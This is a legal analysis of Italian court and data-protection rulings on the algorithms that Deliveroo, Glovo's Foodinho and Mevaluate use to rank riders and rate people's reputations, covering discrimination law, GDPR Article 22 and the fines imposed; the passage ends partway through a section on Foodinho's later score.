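# Italian rulings on private algorithms: Deliveroo's rider ranking, the Garante's fines and the Mevaluate reputation rating

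## The disputes, the institutions and the law

Since 2016 Italian courts and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, have decided disputes over algorithms that three private bodies use to score people. Deliveroo Italy and Foodinho, the Italian company of the Spanish platform Glovo, are food delivery platforms that used algorithms to share out working hours and orders among their riders, who deliver by bicycle or scooter. The third body, Mevaluate, calculates a "reputational rating" for people and companies from documents such as criminal, tax and civil court records.

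In each dispute, the score could affect someone's work or standing, and the people being scored could not inspect how it was calculated. Deliveroo's riders knew that reliability and participation counted, but the company neither published its method of calculation nor explained it in court, as the Tribunale di Bologna noted in its order of 31 December 2020. The Garante also found that Deliveroo was not open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and booked shifts, according to the legal news service JD Supra. In the Mevaluate case, the Garante's lawyers argued that members had no way of knowing the algorithm that rated them, and the Corte di Cassazione (2021) agreed.

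The cases have less in common legally. The Bologna case concerned discrimination law, the Garante's fines concerned the duties of a company that manages workers by algorithm, and the Mevaluate litigation concerned whether people can validly consent to a calculation they do not understand.

### The parties

Deliveroo entered the Italian market in 2015. It treated its riders as *parasubordinati*, people who are formally self-employed but work in continuous coordination with one client. The local branches of three unions in CGIL, a national trade union confederation, sued the company in Bologna: Filt for transport and logistics, Filcams for catering and services, and Nidil for workers on atypical contracts. They did not name any injured riders. Italian law allows this when discrimination affects a group whose members cannot be individually identified, in this case all riders who took part, or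 meant to take part, in a strike. Deliveroo objected that the unions had not proved that they had riders among their members. The judge answered that they did not need to, because their statutes committed them to fighting discrimination at work.

Foodinho has its registered office in Italy, and GlovoApp23, the company behind the Glovo app, controls it. The Garante's 2021 order against Foodinho was the authority's first decision about riders, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

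The name "Mevaluate" refers to several bodies. Galli (2023), in *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione*, lists a holding company that owns the algorithm, an Italian company, and a non-profit, Associazione Mevaluate Onlus, which fought the case in court. The stated aim was to counter fake or embellished profiles by giving third parties an impartial measure of a person's credibility. The service continued after the litigation. By late 2023 another non-profit, Crop News, was running the platform and publishing the ratings, which Mevaluate's algorithm still produced.

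### Who decides, and whom a decision binds

In a discrimination case, a labour tribunal, which is a court of first instance, can declare a practice discriminatory, order the company to stop it and undo its effects, award damages (including for non-financial harm) and make the company pay to publish the decision in a newspaper. Deliveroo had abandoned the disputed booking system on 2 November 2020, less than two months before the Bologna ruling, so the tribunal had no ongoing practice to stop. The judge, Chiara Zompì, still ruled on the past conduct. She required Deliveroo to put the order on its website and in its platform's frequently asked questions, pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and pay the unions €50,000.

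An order of this kind settles one dispute between the parties to it. Other courts do not have to follow it, so any wider influence comes from its reasoning. Nardocci (2021) describes this order as the first time a national judge had censured the discriminatory working of Deliveroo's booking platform. She sees the Garante's orders of the next summer as following its example, although the Garante was not obliged to do so.

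The Garante is an administrative authority with a four-member board, and it can act without a claimant. It can send inspectors, as it did to Foodinho's offices on six days between December 2022 and July 2023, before issuing its order of 13 November 2024 (Garante Privacy, 2024). It can also ban a company from processing personal data, require changes and impose fines. Its 2016 decision on Mevaluate banned every present and future operation on personal data connected with the rating service. In 2021 it combined fines with instructions, such as requiring Deliveroo to set up periodic checks on whether its algorithms gave correct and accurate results.

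The Garante's orders bind the company they address. They also show other companies how the authority is likely to treat similar systems, but the company that receives an order can challenge it before an ordinary tribunal, which may disagree with the authority. Mevaluate did so in Rome and won most of its case in 2018. Foodinho's €2.6 million fine also went to court, where the judges clarified what a tribunal may do with a contested fine, as Resta (2023) explains in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*.

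The Court of Cassation, or Cassazione, is the highest civil court, above the tribunals. It reviews whether the lower court applied the law correctly, without hearing the evidence again. If the lower court did not, the Cassazione can quash the decision and send the case back, or decide the case itself where no further facts need establishing. When it sends a case back, it sets out a "principle of law" that the lower court must apply. In May 2021 the Cassazione returned the Mevaluate case to the Rome tribunal on these terms, for a differently composed panel of judges to decide.

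For everybody else, the principle carries great authority but is not strictly binding, because Italian law has no general rule of binding precedent. In the Bologna order, for example, Judge Zompì had to decide whether discrimination law, which protects "personal beliefs", also protects union activity. The Cassazione had ruled earlier in 2020, in a different dispute, that it does. The judge quoted that ruling at length and adopted it, remarking that there was no reason to depart from it. A judge who saw a reason could have departed from it, at the risk of reversal on appeal.

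### Were the riders employees?

Discrimination law developed largely around employees, but Deliveroo's contracts treated riders as self-employed. The unions therefore needed a legal basis for applying that law to riders, and the Bologna order provides more than one.

Article 2 of Legislative Decree 81/2015 extends the rules on employment to some people who are not employees. It covers work that is mainly personal and continuous, where the client organises how the worker performs it. Since a 2019 reform, it has expressly included work organised through digital platforms. The reform also loosened the conditions. Parliament replaced "exclusively" personal work with "mainly" personal work, and deleted the phrase "also with reference to" time and place from the description of how the client organises the work.

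In judgment 1663/2020, the Cassazione interpreted the article as it stood before the 2019 amendments. It placed the workers concerned in a "grey zone" between self-employment and employment. In the court's view, the legislature had made a policy choice to give these workers the same protection as employees when the client organises their work to such an extent that they become comparable to employees, whatever the contract calls the relationship. It had not tried to settle what such workers really are. The court added that the 2019 amendments showed that the legislature wanted to encourage generous readings of the article.

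The Tribunale di Bologna concluded from this that the whole of employment law now extended to riders. It reached that conclusion too quickly, because Article 2 depends on how a particular client organises the work, and the judge made no detailed findings about Deliveroo at this point in the order. But the case did not depend on this conclusion, because a more direct argument was available.

Article 47-quinquies of the same decree, also introduced by the 2019 reform, covers genuinely self-employed riders who deliver goods for others in urban areas, by bicycle or motor vehicle, through platforms. It gives them the same protections as employees against discrimination and for their freedom and dignity, expressly including access to the platform. Parliament passed the law confirming the article on 2 November 2019, and the unions sued Deliveroo on 16 December. The judge also cited Legislative Decree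 216/2003, the Italian statute against discrimination at work, which covers access to work "both self-employed and employed".

Because these provisions were available, the judge called any further inquiry into the riders' status superfluous. The Bologna order therefore did not classify Deliveroo's riders as employees, although readers sometimes think it did. It comes closest much later, where the judge remarks that Deliveroo's insistence that they were self-employed did not seem fully in line with recent case law, namely judgment 1663/2020 and a Palermo ruling of November 2020.

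Since the decisions of 2016 to 2024, the rules on classifying riders have moved in their favour. According to a Senate dossier, article 12 of Decree-Law 62/2026, an emergency measure that Parliament later converted into law, covers how the delivery workers protected by article 47-quinquies are classified. Radiocor's *Lavoro* describes the article as a presumption of employment, which leaves the platform to show that a worker is genuinely independent. In July 2026, *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali, decreto e subordinazione* (Weisz, 2026) reported that the government's draft of a further decree would extend the presumption to all platform workers. That decree, number 208/2026, implements the EU directive on platform work and has been in force since 2 December 2026, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026).

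### Data protection: the old Code and the GDPR

Data protection law applies to people whatever contract they work under. The *controller* under this law is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for it. *Profiling* is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Every use of personal data needs a *legal basis*, a ground recognised by the law, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract with that person.

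It can be hard to identify the controller when a local company works with a foreign group's software. In Foodinho's case, this also affected which country's authority could act. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* records that the Spanish authority agreed on 21 November 2019 that the Italian one was competent, because the processing substantially affected riders who worked only in Italy. According to the official summary in Corte di Cassazione's *Personalita' (diritti della)* (2023), the court later held that the trial court must establish, as a question of fact, whether a foreign parent directs the processing or the local company has real autonomy over it.

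The law changed during these disputes. Until May 2018 the main Italian text was the Privacy Code, Legislative Decree 196/2003, which implemented a 1995 EU directive. Article 23 of the Code generally allowed a private body to process personal data only with the person's express consent. Consent was valid only if the person gave it freely and specifically, for a "clearly identified" use, after receiving the information the Code required, and if it was recorded in writing. The words "clearly identified" were important in the Mevaluate case.

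The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied directly since May 2018, alongside an amended Privacy Code. Consent is one of several legal bases for processing data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The regulation also allows much heavier fines. If a company breaches several provisions in the same or linked processing, the total fine may not exceed the limit for the gravest breach. The Corte di Cassazione applied this rule in 2023 and summarises it in *Privacy*.

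The courts judged Mevaluate under the old Code because the Garante's ban dated from 2016, while the orders against Foodinho and Deliveroo fall under the GDPR. How much this difference matters is debatable. Bassini and Pollicino (2021), in *La Cassazione sul “consenso algoritmico”*, find the principles of the first Mevaluate ruling fully consistent with the GDPR. On consent that seems right, since valid consent required prior information before 2018 and still does. But the Mevaluate rulings interpret consent under article 23 of the Code and do not apply Article 22 of the GDPR, so Galli treats the outcome under the GDPR as a hypothetical that needs separate analysis.

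### The decisions in order

| Date | Deciding body | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2016 | Garante | Mevaluate rating | Banned all processing of personal data for the service |
| 4 April 2018 | Rome tribunal | Mevaluate rating | Lifted the ban, except for profiles of non-members |
| 31 December 2020 | Bologna tribunal | Deliveroo shift booking | Found indirect discrimination; awarded €50,000 |
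| 25 May 2021 | Cassazione (order 14381) | Mevaluate rating | Quashed the 2018 ruling; sent the case back to Rome |
| 10 June 2021 | Garante (order 234) | Foodinho rider management | Fined Foodinho €2.6 million; required changes |
| 22 July 2021 | Garante (order 285) | Deliveroo rider management | Fined Deliveroo €2.5 million; required changes |
| 22 June 2022 | Rome tribunal | Mevaluate rating | Found the information to members inadequate |
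| 22 September 2023 | Cassazione (order 27189) | Foodinho rider management | Clarified the limits on fines and the courts' powers over them |
| 6 October 2023 | Cassazione (order 28358) | Mevaluate rating | Upheld Mevaluate's appeal |
| 13 November 2024 | Garante (order 675) | Foodinho rider management | Fined Foodinho a second time |

Mevaluate eventually won its case over the reputation rating, although the Cassazione had ruled against it in May 2021. The 2021 order attracted a great deal of comment, much of it within weeks and therefore before the later rulings. The Rome tribunal took the case up again and ruled against Mevaluate in June 2022. Mevaluate went back to the Cassazione, which found in its favor in October 2023. Galli describes the 2023 order as the court's second and definitive ruling on the rating, and Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico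 dei dati personali*, also reads it as a decision on the merits. The 2021 principle that people must be able to know an algorithm's "executive scheme" before they consent to it therefore has to be read together with the 2023 order.

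## Indirect discrimination: the Bologna ruling on Deliveroo's booking system

Deliveroo's ranking determined how early a rider could choose the next week's working hours. The Tribunale di Bologna used the standard contract, the company's website and the testimony of three witnesses to work out how the ranking operated. The unions called Antonio Prisco, a rider, and Silvia Simoncini, a union official, and Deliveroo called Martino Madelli.

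### How riders booked their hours

Riders had two ways to receive orders. With free log-in, they opened the app and went online immediately. With self-service booking (SSB), they opened a calendar each Monday and reserved sessions for the following week, choosing the hours and delivery zone. The 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11:00 and the next 25% from 15:00. The other 60% had to wait until 17:00 and choose from the remaining sessions.

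Two indices made up the statistics. The reliability index fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in within the first 15 minutes. A rider who logged in after 20 minutes could still deliver, but the session counted as missed. The app checked the phone's location and accepted a log-in only inside the booked zone, so riders could not protect their score by logging in from home. The peak-participation index counted how often a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, the most important hours for home delivery.

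Deliveroo calculated the statistics over 14 days of work. Cancelling a session at least 24 hours ahead did no harm, but the parties disagreed about later cancellations. Deliveroo said that these had no effect either, but it warned riders on its own website that the day would count among the 14 and could lower their statistics. Madelli first denied any effect on reliability, then accepted that a late cancellation could reduce participation. Prisco testified that reliability fell from 86% to 81% after late cancellations, enough to drop a rider from the second group to the third. Judge Zompì found that late cancellation could harm a rider's score.

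Prisco had booked in all three groups and estimated that a rider could get up to 40 hours a week in the first, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third, where sometimes no hours were left. These figures are one rider's recollections, but Madelli agreed that the first group had more choice.

Much of the commentary calls this ranking "Frank", including Barbera (2021), *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione*, and Borzaga and Mazzetti (2022), *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei lavoratori*. Deliveroo told the court that Frank was the algorithm that assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics. Zompì ruled against the conditions for booking sessions but did not address how Deliveroo assigned orders, which the Garante took up in 2021.

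### Two riders miss the same session

Suppose Anna and Bruno each have 20 booked sessions in the 14 counted days, including one on Saturday at 20:00. Both miss only the Saturday session, Anna because she is on strike and Bruno because he would rather stay in. Each would lose one peak appearance and, if reliability were simply the share of booked sessions attended, would score 95% instead of 100%. If the cut-off for the 11:00 group were 96% that week, both would have to wait until 15:00. On Prisco's estimates, the most each could book would fall from about 40 hours to about 17.

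These figures are illustrative, because Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, the weight of each index or the cut-offs. But in the example the system treats Anna exactly as it treats Bruno, which is what the unions objected to.

Each group was also a fixed share of the workforce, so a rider's position depended on what other riders did. If only half the riders had joined Saturday's strike, they would have fallen behind the colleagues who worked, whereas a strike by everybody would hardly have changed the ranking.

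### From a missed session to discrimination

Legislative Decree 216/2003 prohibits discrimination at work based on religion, personal beliefs, disability, age or sexual orientation. Under the decree, a practice that looks neutral is indirectly discriminatory if it may put people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage, even if the company did not intend this.

The unions first had to bring strikes within that list, which the Cassazione's 2020 ruling on "personal beliefs" allowed them to do. Purificato (2021) explains in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* that doing so gave the unions a lighter burden of proof and the right to bring a collective claim without naming a victim. An older procedure against anti-union conduct, in the Workers' Statute of 1970, would have been riskier because courts had traditionally reserved it for employees, as Borzaga and Mazzetti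 point out.

The riders already had contracts, so Purificato asks whether booking a shift counts as "access to employment", and answers that it does because the EU Court of Justice reads the phrase broadly. That answer seems right for Deliveroo's riders, whose contracts guaranteed them no work. They obtained work only by getting into a session.

Deliveroo acknowledged that it did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider had missed a session. The unions called this "blindness" and the company called it "unawareness" (*incoscienza*). Deliveroo argued in its defence that a system that ignores reasons cannot single out strikers. Zompì saw the discrimination in this very feature. Only Anna was exercising a constitutional right, so a system that counts her absence the same as Bruno's reduces her access to future work because she went on strike.

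The burden of proof then shifted. In discrimination cases, the claimant has to present facts, which can include statistics, from which a court can presume discrimination. The defendant then has to prove that there was none. The unions had the booking rules and Simoncini's testimony that riders were reluctant to strike because they would lose future work as well as the day's pay. Deliveroo did not disclose its formula, and Zompì held this against the company in the dispute about late cancellations, on the principle that the party closest to the evidence should produce it. Barbera links this to EU case law, under which a lack of transparency can count as evidence of discrimination, though not conclusively.

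Madelli's testimony further weakened Deliveroo's claim that its system was blind to riders' reasons for missing shifts. Deliveroo's internal procedures recognised two excuses: an accident that kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, and a technical failure of the site. In these cases the company used a program that simulated attendance, so that the rider kept their earlier statistics. Zompì concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account when it wanted to, and had deliberately chosen not to do so for strikes or illness. Deliveroo might have argued that other excuses were impractical to check, since a sick child is harder to verify than a system crash, but the order records no such argument.

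An indirectly discriminatory practice is still lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Deliveroo argued that it could legitimately track missed sessions because the riders were self-employed. The argument is weak. As Barbera observes, self-employment bears on whom discrimination law protects, and the law covered the riders anyway. Their self-employment does not explain why the company needed to penalise strikers.

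Deliveroo could have argued instead that it needed a dependable number of riders at dinner time. That would have meant passing a demanding test, since EU case law requires proof of a real business need and of proportionate means, according to Perulli's *La discriminazione algoritmica* (2021). Zompì did not rule out rankings altogether. She did not object to rewarding riders who cancelled early, but to the fact that riders could not excuse an absence by proving a legally protected reason. This suggests that a ranking with a working procedure for excuses might have survived.

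### Deliveroo's other defences

Deliveroo pointed out that booking was optional and that riders could use free log-in instead. Zompì replied that a second route to work does not remove discrimination from the first. She added only that free log-in was probably marginal, at least in some places. The website allowed it only where a session was still available, and Prisco had never managed to find one. Madelli thought it unlikely, though possible, that bookings would fill every slot in a zone. This evidence is thin, and Zompì's first reply is stronger, especially as Deliveroo itself promoted the "privileges" of the priority group.

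The company also said that riders could cancel in advance. This would defeat the purpose of a strike, because Deliveroo would have time to find replacements and the strike would cause little or no economic harm. Italian case law allows strikes without notice. Riders could also log in and then refuse every order, but they would first have to travel to the delivery zone. Zompì considered this incompatible with a strike, which means staying away from work completely, and even less realistic for someone ill at home.

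Deliveroo also argued that the system benefited riders as a whole, since a cancelled session became available to someone else. Zompì accepted that early cancellation was useful but replied that this did not justify ignoring every lawful reason for cancelling late.

Finally, Deliveroo argued that the case had become pointless because it had withdrawn the system. But it had never admitted that the system was discriminatory, and the unions still wanted a declaration and damages. Only their request for an order to change the system was now pointless. Perulli takes the withdrawal as a sign that the ranking was never strictly necessary, though the judge did not use this argument. The withdrawal is suggestive evidence at best. Fava (2021), in *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo*, notes that a new collective agreement had introduced rules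 on ranking, so Deliveroo may have dropped a useful system for other reasons.

### Direct or indirect?

Barbera argues that the judge could have found direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. If Deliveroo could excuse absences and deliberately chose not to excuse strikes, the neutral rule starts to look like a way of penalising strikers. Barbera relies on *CHEZ*, a 2015 case in which the EU Court of Justice held that discrimination is direct if ethnic origin determined the decision to impose the treatment. The classification matters because a company can almost never justify direct discrimination. As an example of the narrow exception, Carinci notes in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano* that a union may require its officials to share its ideology.

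Borzaga and Mazzetti defend the judge's classification, arguing that the practice was legitimate in itself but its effects harmed a particular group. They concede, however, that the two coded exceptions support the idea that Deliveroo acted intentionally.

On the evidence before the court, indirect discrimination fits the case better than direct discrimination. Deliveroo refused to excuse strikers, but also the sick, parents and people who did not turn up. To show direct discrimination, the unions would have needed evidence that Deliveroo adopted the rule because of strikes. They did allege that Deliveroo introduced the ranking just as riders began to strike in 2017 and 2018, but the court made no finding on this. The choice between direct and indirect discrimination did not change the outcome, because Deliveroo failed to justify the system.

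### Illness, childcare and the missing statistics

Zompì extended the same reasoning to riders who miss a session because of illness, disability or the care of a child. Disability is on the decree's list, but ordinary illness and childcare are not. A claim on those grounds would also have to show, for example, that the rule particularly disadvantages disabled people, or women under the separate law on sex discrimination. Early cancellation can also be a better defence here, because a rider with a medical appointment next week loses nothing by giving notice, whereas a striker loses the effect of the strike. The ruling is strongest for workers who take part in union action, the only group mentioned in the judge's formal conclusion about indirect discrimination.

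Fava, a practising labour lawyer, objects that the judge condemned a potential harm without citing any actual case of discrimination. The unions indeed did not produce a striker who had fallen from one group to another, and Prisco's own drop followed late cancellations, with no mention of a strike. Perulli answers that the law no longer requires a measured difference between groups of people, and that the risk of disadvantage is enough. The decree supports this reading, since it covers practices that "may" put people at a disadvantage.

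Perulli is more persuasive on liability. Under Deliveroo's own rules, a missed session lowered a rider's reliability score, and a lower score could mean later access to booking. The unions did not need a sample of strikers to show this penalty, but they would have needed data to show how many strikers lost their place and how many hours of work they lost as a result.

### The remedy and its limits

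Besides ordering publication, Zompì awarded the unions €50,000, a sum she set by judicial estimate because the practice was nationwide, systematic and public. She awarded it to the unions in their own right because the practice had weakened their ability to represent riders, and she also intended it as a deterrent. Fassina (2021), in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo*, goes further and calls it punitive damages. Fassina, who heads the legal office of CGIL, the confederation to which the unions belong, describes the ranking as a hidden disciplinary power used to punish riders by withholding work.

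Zompì decided the case at first instance, in a summary procedure, and noted the limits of such an inquiry. She heard the parties' witnesses and read their documents, but could not examine the ranking calculation. The order therefore establishes that the booking rules disadvantaged strikers, but reveals little about the algorithm.

### Palermo, 2023: Glovo's excellence score

Three years later, local branches of the same unions brought a similar case against Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled on 17 November that three of the four criteria in its "excellence score" were discriminatory. As at Deliveroo, a better score allowed riders to book earlier. The criteria were:

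- customer ratings, which the unions did not challenge;
- "contribution", the number of deliveries in the previous 28 days;
- work in high-demand hours, around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays;
- no-shows in booked slots.

Foodinho raised an objection like Fava's, that the unions had described only hypothetical discrimination. The judge, Fabio Montalto, answered that a collective claim doesn't require an actual episode of discrimination, only a practice with a real and concrete potential to discriminate. Foodinho also said that few slots ever filled up. Montalto replied that some still did, and that choosing one's hours before others was an advantage in itself.

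Montalto's ruling on no-shows closely follows the Bologna reasoning, although he does not cite that order on this point. He had firmer authority than Zompì, because in July 2021 the Cassazione's joint chambers had confirmed that "personal beliefs" cover union rights and that unions may sue to defend them. Foodinho said that no-shows made up only 5% of the score, and that strikers could check in and then refuse orders without penalty. Montalto held that riders were free to choose how to strike, and that not turning up was as lawful as turning up and refusing to work.

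In Bologna, Zompì had objected that riders could not excuse their absence. Montalto went further, holding that even letting riders declare the reason would not solve the problem, because strikers have no duty to declare it. Platforms cannot make an exception for strikers they cannot identify, so the safest course may be to stop counting no-shows altogether.

Montalto also extended the idea from absence to productivity. In his view, the contribution and high-demand criteria disadvantaged riders who were older, disabled or had family to care for, because Foodinho made riders compete while deliberately ignoring their circumstances. This argument is much broader, since almost any reward for output favours people with more time and energy. As in Bologna, part of it goes beyond the decree's list of protected grounds, which does not include family responsibilities.

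The finding on religion shows the problem with deciding without data. Montalto held that the high-demand criterion disadvantaged observant Jews, who may not work on the Sabbath. But the Sabbath ends at nightfall on Saturday, which in winter comes before dinner time, and he did not work out how many hours these riders lost.

Foodinho made these conclusions easier to reach because it gave no business reason for its criteria and claimed only that they protected the riders. Carinci stresses that both companies lost largely because they did not meet their burden of proof. So neither court has had to weigh a well-documented need for riders at peak hours against the disadvantage to some riders.

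The unions lost on one point, their claim that Foodinho's limits on failed facial recognition checks discriminated by geographical origin. Riders had to pass the check, and the number of failed attempts allowed differed by city: eight in Palermo, 17 in Turin and 18 in L'Aquila. Montalto rejected the claim because the limit depended on where riders worked, not where they came from, and riders in different cities did not compete for the same slots. He also considered the check a proportionate way to stop riders from illegally passing on their accounts.

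The Tribunale di Palermo ordered Foodinho to end the discrimination and, after hearing the unions, to adopt a plan to remove its effects. Bologna could not make such an order, but Palermo could because Foodinho was still using the score. Foodinho also had to pay the unions €40,000 and post the judgment on its rider recruitment page for at least 30 days. Montalto refused to add a penalty of €500 for each day of delay, reasoning that the company would have to reorganise its work substantially and that the unions could return to court if it failed to comply.

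## Safeguards for automated decisions: the Garante's orders against Foodinho and Deliveroo

Discrimination law helped groups of riders, such as strikers, whom a ranking put at a disadvantage. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, so the Garante could apply it to any rider whose access to work depended on an algorithm.

The article permits a solely automated decision with significant effects if, for example, it is necessary for a contract with the person. A company relying on this exception must satisfy paragraph 3, which requires it at least to let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

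### How Foodinho scored riders and assigned orders

When the Garante inspected Foodinho in July 2019, the company's excellence score determined which riders could book their one-hour slots first. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) gives the score's weights: 35% for work in high-demand hours, 35% for "efficiency", 15% for customer ratings, 10% for completed orders and 5% for ratings from restaurants and shops.

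A document from Glovo's Spanish parent company, which the Garante obtained through the Spanish authority, gives a formula for the high-demand component. The component was the smaller of 1 and *n*/60, where *n* is the number of deliveries the rider made in high-demand hours over 28 days. On the score's scale of 0 to 100, 60 deliveries would earn the full 35 points and 30 would earn 17.5. High-demand slots did not count if the rider had chosen fewer than five of them in seven days.

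Efficiency depended on checking in on time and accepting orders within 30 seconds. Ratings could only lower a rider's ranking, because the system counted negative feedback and ignored praise. A rider whom every customer liked could still rank low for refusing orders or not working on Saturday evenings.

A second algorithm, Jarvis, assigned orders within each slot. It used the rider's GPS position and vehicle type, the pick-up and delivery addresses, and any special requirements of the order. Foodinho did not fully explain how Jarvis worked or how it interacted with the excellence score, although the Garante asked.

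### What Deliveroo's Frank did

The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) treats Frank as separate from the booking statistics, as Deliveroo had done in Bologna. Frank chose among the online riders in a zone based on at least their location, their vehicle, and the positions of the restaurant and customer. If the chosen rider did not take the order within 60 seconds, the system passed it to another rider.

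Deliveroo never said that it had abandoned Frank, its algorithm for assigning orders, along with the priority booking system. The Garante reasoned that an algorithm that does not assign orders at random must use criteria to choose between riders, and that Deliveroo had not disclosed all of them. The company's systems stored many possible criteria, including each rider's acceptance rate over the last 100 orders and the share of sessions cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, but the Garante did not establish whether Frank used them.

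### Were these automated decisions with significant effects?

Foodinho argued that its decisions were not solely automated, because people set the parameters of the score and adjusted them to local needs. The Garante rightly rejected this argument. Somebody has to set the parameters of any such system, so if that were enough to avoid Article 22, the article would almost never apply. Foodinho's staff could also correct a score by hand, for example after a rider complained about a bad rating. But ratings were only one part of the score, and the company had told inspectors that scoring was "generally automated".

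Both companies also denied that the effects were significant. Deliveroo said that a rider with a late booking time might miss their preferred hours or zone, but called this a minor inconvenience. Foodinho said that the score mattered only when too many riders wanted the same slot, and that it kept some places open to everyone, though it never said how many. The Garante answered that slots filled up as the priority riders booked, so riders with low scores could be deprived of work. This is convincing for shift booking, especially given the testimony in Bologna that riders in the last group sometimes found no hours left.

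The case is weaker for order assignment. Losing one delivery to a rider closer to the restaurant reduces a rider's income only slightly, and Deliveroo paid something to online riders who received fewer than a minimum of 1.5 orders. An algorithm that repeatedly passed over the same rider could seriously reduce that rider's income. But the Garante did not measure how either algorithm distributed orders, partly because of the companies' secrecy, and it largely assessed assignment together with booking.

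The Garante was more generous about the contract exception, accepting in both cases, with almost no argument, that the processing was necessary for the riders' contracts. A delivery service of this size probably does need some automated method of assigning orders. Ranking riders for shifts seems less necessary, since Deliveroo kept operating after it abandoned its ranking. Under a stricter reading of "necessary", the rankings would have needed another exception, and better complaint procedures alone would not have made them lawful.

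Instead, the companies lost on paragraph 3. The Garante found no sign that Deliveroo had put the required safeguards in place. Foodinho pointed to its chat, email address and help desks, but the Garante saw no evidence that these allowed riders to contest automated decisions, or that riders knew they could. The first finding against Foodinho seems a little harsh, because the company had told inspectors in 2019 that riders could see a breakdown of their score and query it by email or in person. The evidence for the second is strong, because Foodinho later told riders in its privacy notice that it took no automated decisions and created no profiles.

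### The other failures of 2021

The Garante held Foodinho and Deliveroo Italy responsible as controllers, although both argued that their foreign parents made important choices. Foodinho's agreement with GlovoApp23 named Foodinho as the controller. Deliveroo Italy entered riders' data into the platform, could set extra pay and had itself withdrawn the booking system in Italy.

| | Foodinho | Deliveroo |
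|---|---|---|
| Riders affected | 18,684 | About 8,000 |
| Location recorded during work | Every 15 seconds | Every 12 seconds |
| Delivery routes kept | 10 months | 6 months |
| Many other data kept after the rider left | 4 years | 6 years |
| Fine | €2.6 million | €2.5 million |

Riders could not have learned this from the privacy notices. Deliveroo said in its notice that it collected location data "discontinuously" and kept information no longer than it thought necessary. Foodinho said in its notice only that it might receive information about the phone's position. The company replied that a detailed explanation would have made the notice hard to read, and that riders knew the app tracked them anyway. The Garante distinguished between knowing that tracking is possible and understanding what the company does with the data.

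Neither company had carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Foodinho sent the Garante a preliminary document that did not mention automated decisions. The company had written only "N/A" in the section on measures to reduce risk, and had named the British data protection authority as the one to consult.

The companies also gave too many people access to riders' data. Over 600 people had full access at Foodinho. Both companies' systems let staff open the records of riders in other countries, although Deliveroo changed this for Italy within weeks of being inspected. Because the platforms allowed close monitoring of work, the companies should have followed the Workers' Statute, which requires a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate.

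The Garante also criticised both companies for not regularly checking their algorithms' results for accuracy and possible discrimination. Article 22 does not spell out this duty. The Garante drew on recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, and on the Italian ban on discrimination against riders. Nardocci sees the orders as bringing equality back to the centre of the debate on artificial intelligence. The orders required prevention, since the Garante did not identify any group that the algorithms had actually disadvantaged.

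The Garante gave the two companies nearly identical deadlines. Each had 60 days to correct its notices, records, impact assessments and retention periods, provide the Article 22 safeguards and comply with worker-monitoring rules. Each also had 60 days to start checking its algorithms' accuracy and preventing the misuse of customer feedback, and another 90 days to finish. The companies had to repeat the feedback check whenever they changed how feedback affected a score. Deliveroo also had to tell riders exactly how its current assignment system worked and what it was doing with the old booking statistics.

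### A death in Florence and the second Foodinho case

The rider Sebastian Galassi died after a road accident during a delivery for Foodinho in Florence on 1 October 2022. Press reports that the company had deactivated his account led the Garante to open a second investigation, according to its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). Foodinho said that an employee had deactivated the account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The employee had chosen "other" as the reason because the list did not include death. The system then automatically sent a standard deactivation message, although Galassi had not broken any rules.

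On this account, a human made the decision and only the message was automatic. The investigation also found that in 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and recorded 53,861 blocked accounts. Only 36,545 riders had made at least one delivery since January that year, so the number of blocked accounts must include repeated blocks or inactive riders.

The two procedures worked differently:

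- **Deactivation** began with an email about suspected fraud or some other problem, and the account was suspended at once. The rider had six days to reply. Staff assessed any reply, but without one the company sent a second email ending access.
- **Blocking** began with an automated notice, for example because a document had expired or the rider was holding too much cash from customers. Staff checked the rider's response before lifting the block.

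A human therefore became involved in a block only after the rider had lost access to work. An expired document is easy to verify automatically, and some checks protect riders or customers, but a rider could still lose several shifts before anyone looked at a mistake.

The November 2024 order fined Foodinho €5 million, nearly twice the first fine, for breaches affecting more than 35,000 riders. The Garante objected to the automated management of riders and to the collection of their location outside working time. It also banned further use of facial recognition. Foodinho had introduced facial recognition in November 2020 to check that riders were using their own accounts, and said it had stopped using it in July 2022. Riders first photographed an identity document and themselves, then had to take new selfies at random intervals. Those who refused could have their accounts deactivated. The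 Garante had already noted the plan in its 2021 order and reserved the right to investigate it.

Independent technical analysis of the riders' app helped expose the location tracking. A report on the app's data handling prompted a further inspection in July 2023. Such analysis matters because a company's own description can be wrong. In 2019, Deliveroo told inspectors that its app never located riders who were offline. Three weeks later it corrected itself, saying that the app did locate offline riders when they asked for certain services, such as finding a work zone.

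### What had changed since the first fine?

By March 2023 Foodinho had a new excellence score, with weights that differed by city. The Florence version, which applied to Galassi, was quite different from the system the Garante examined in 2019.

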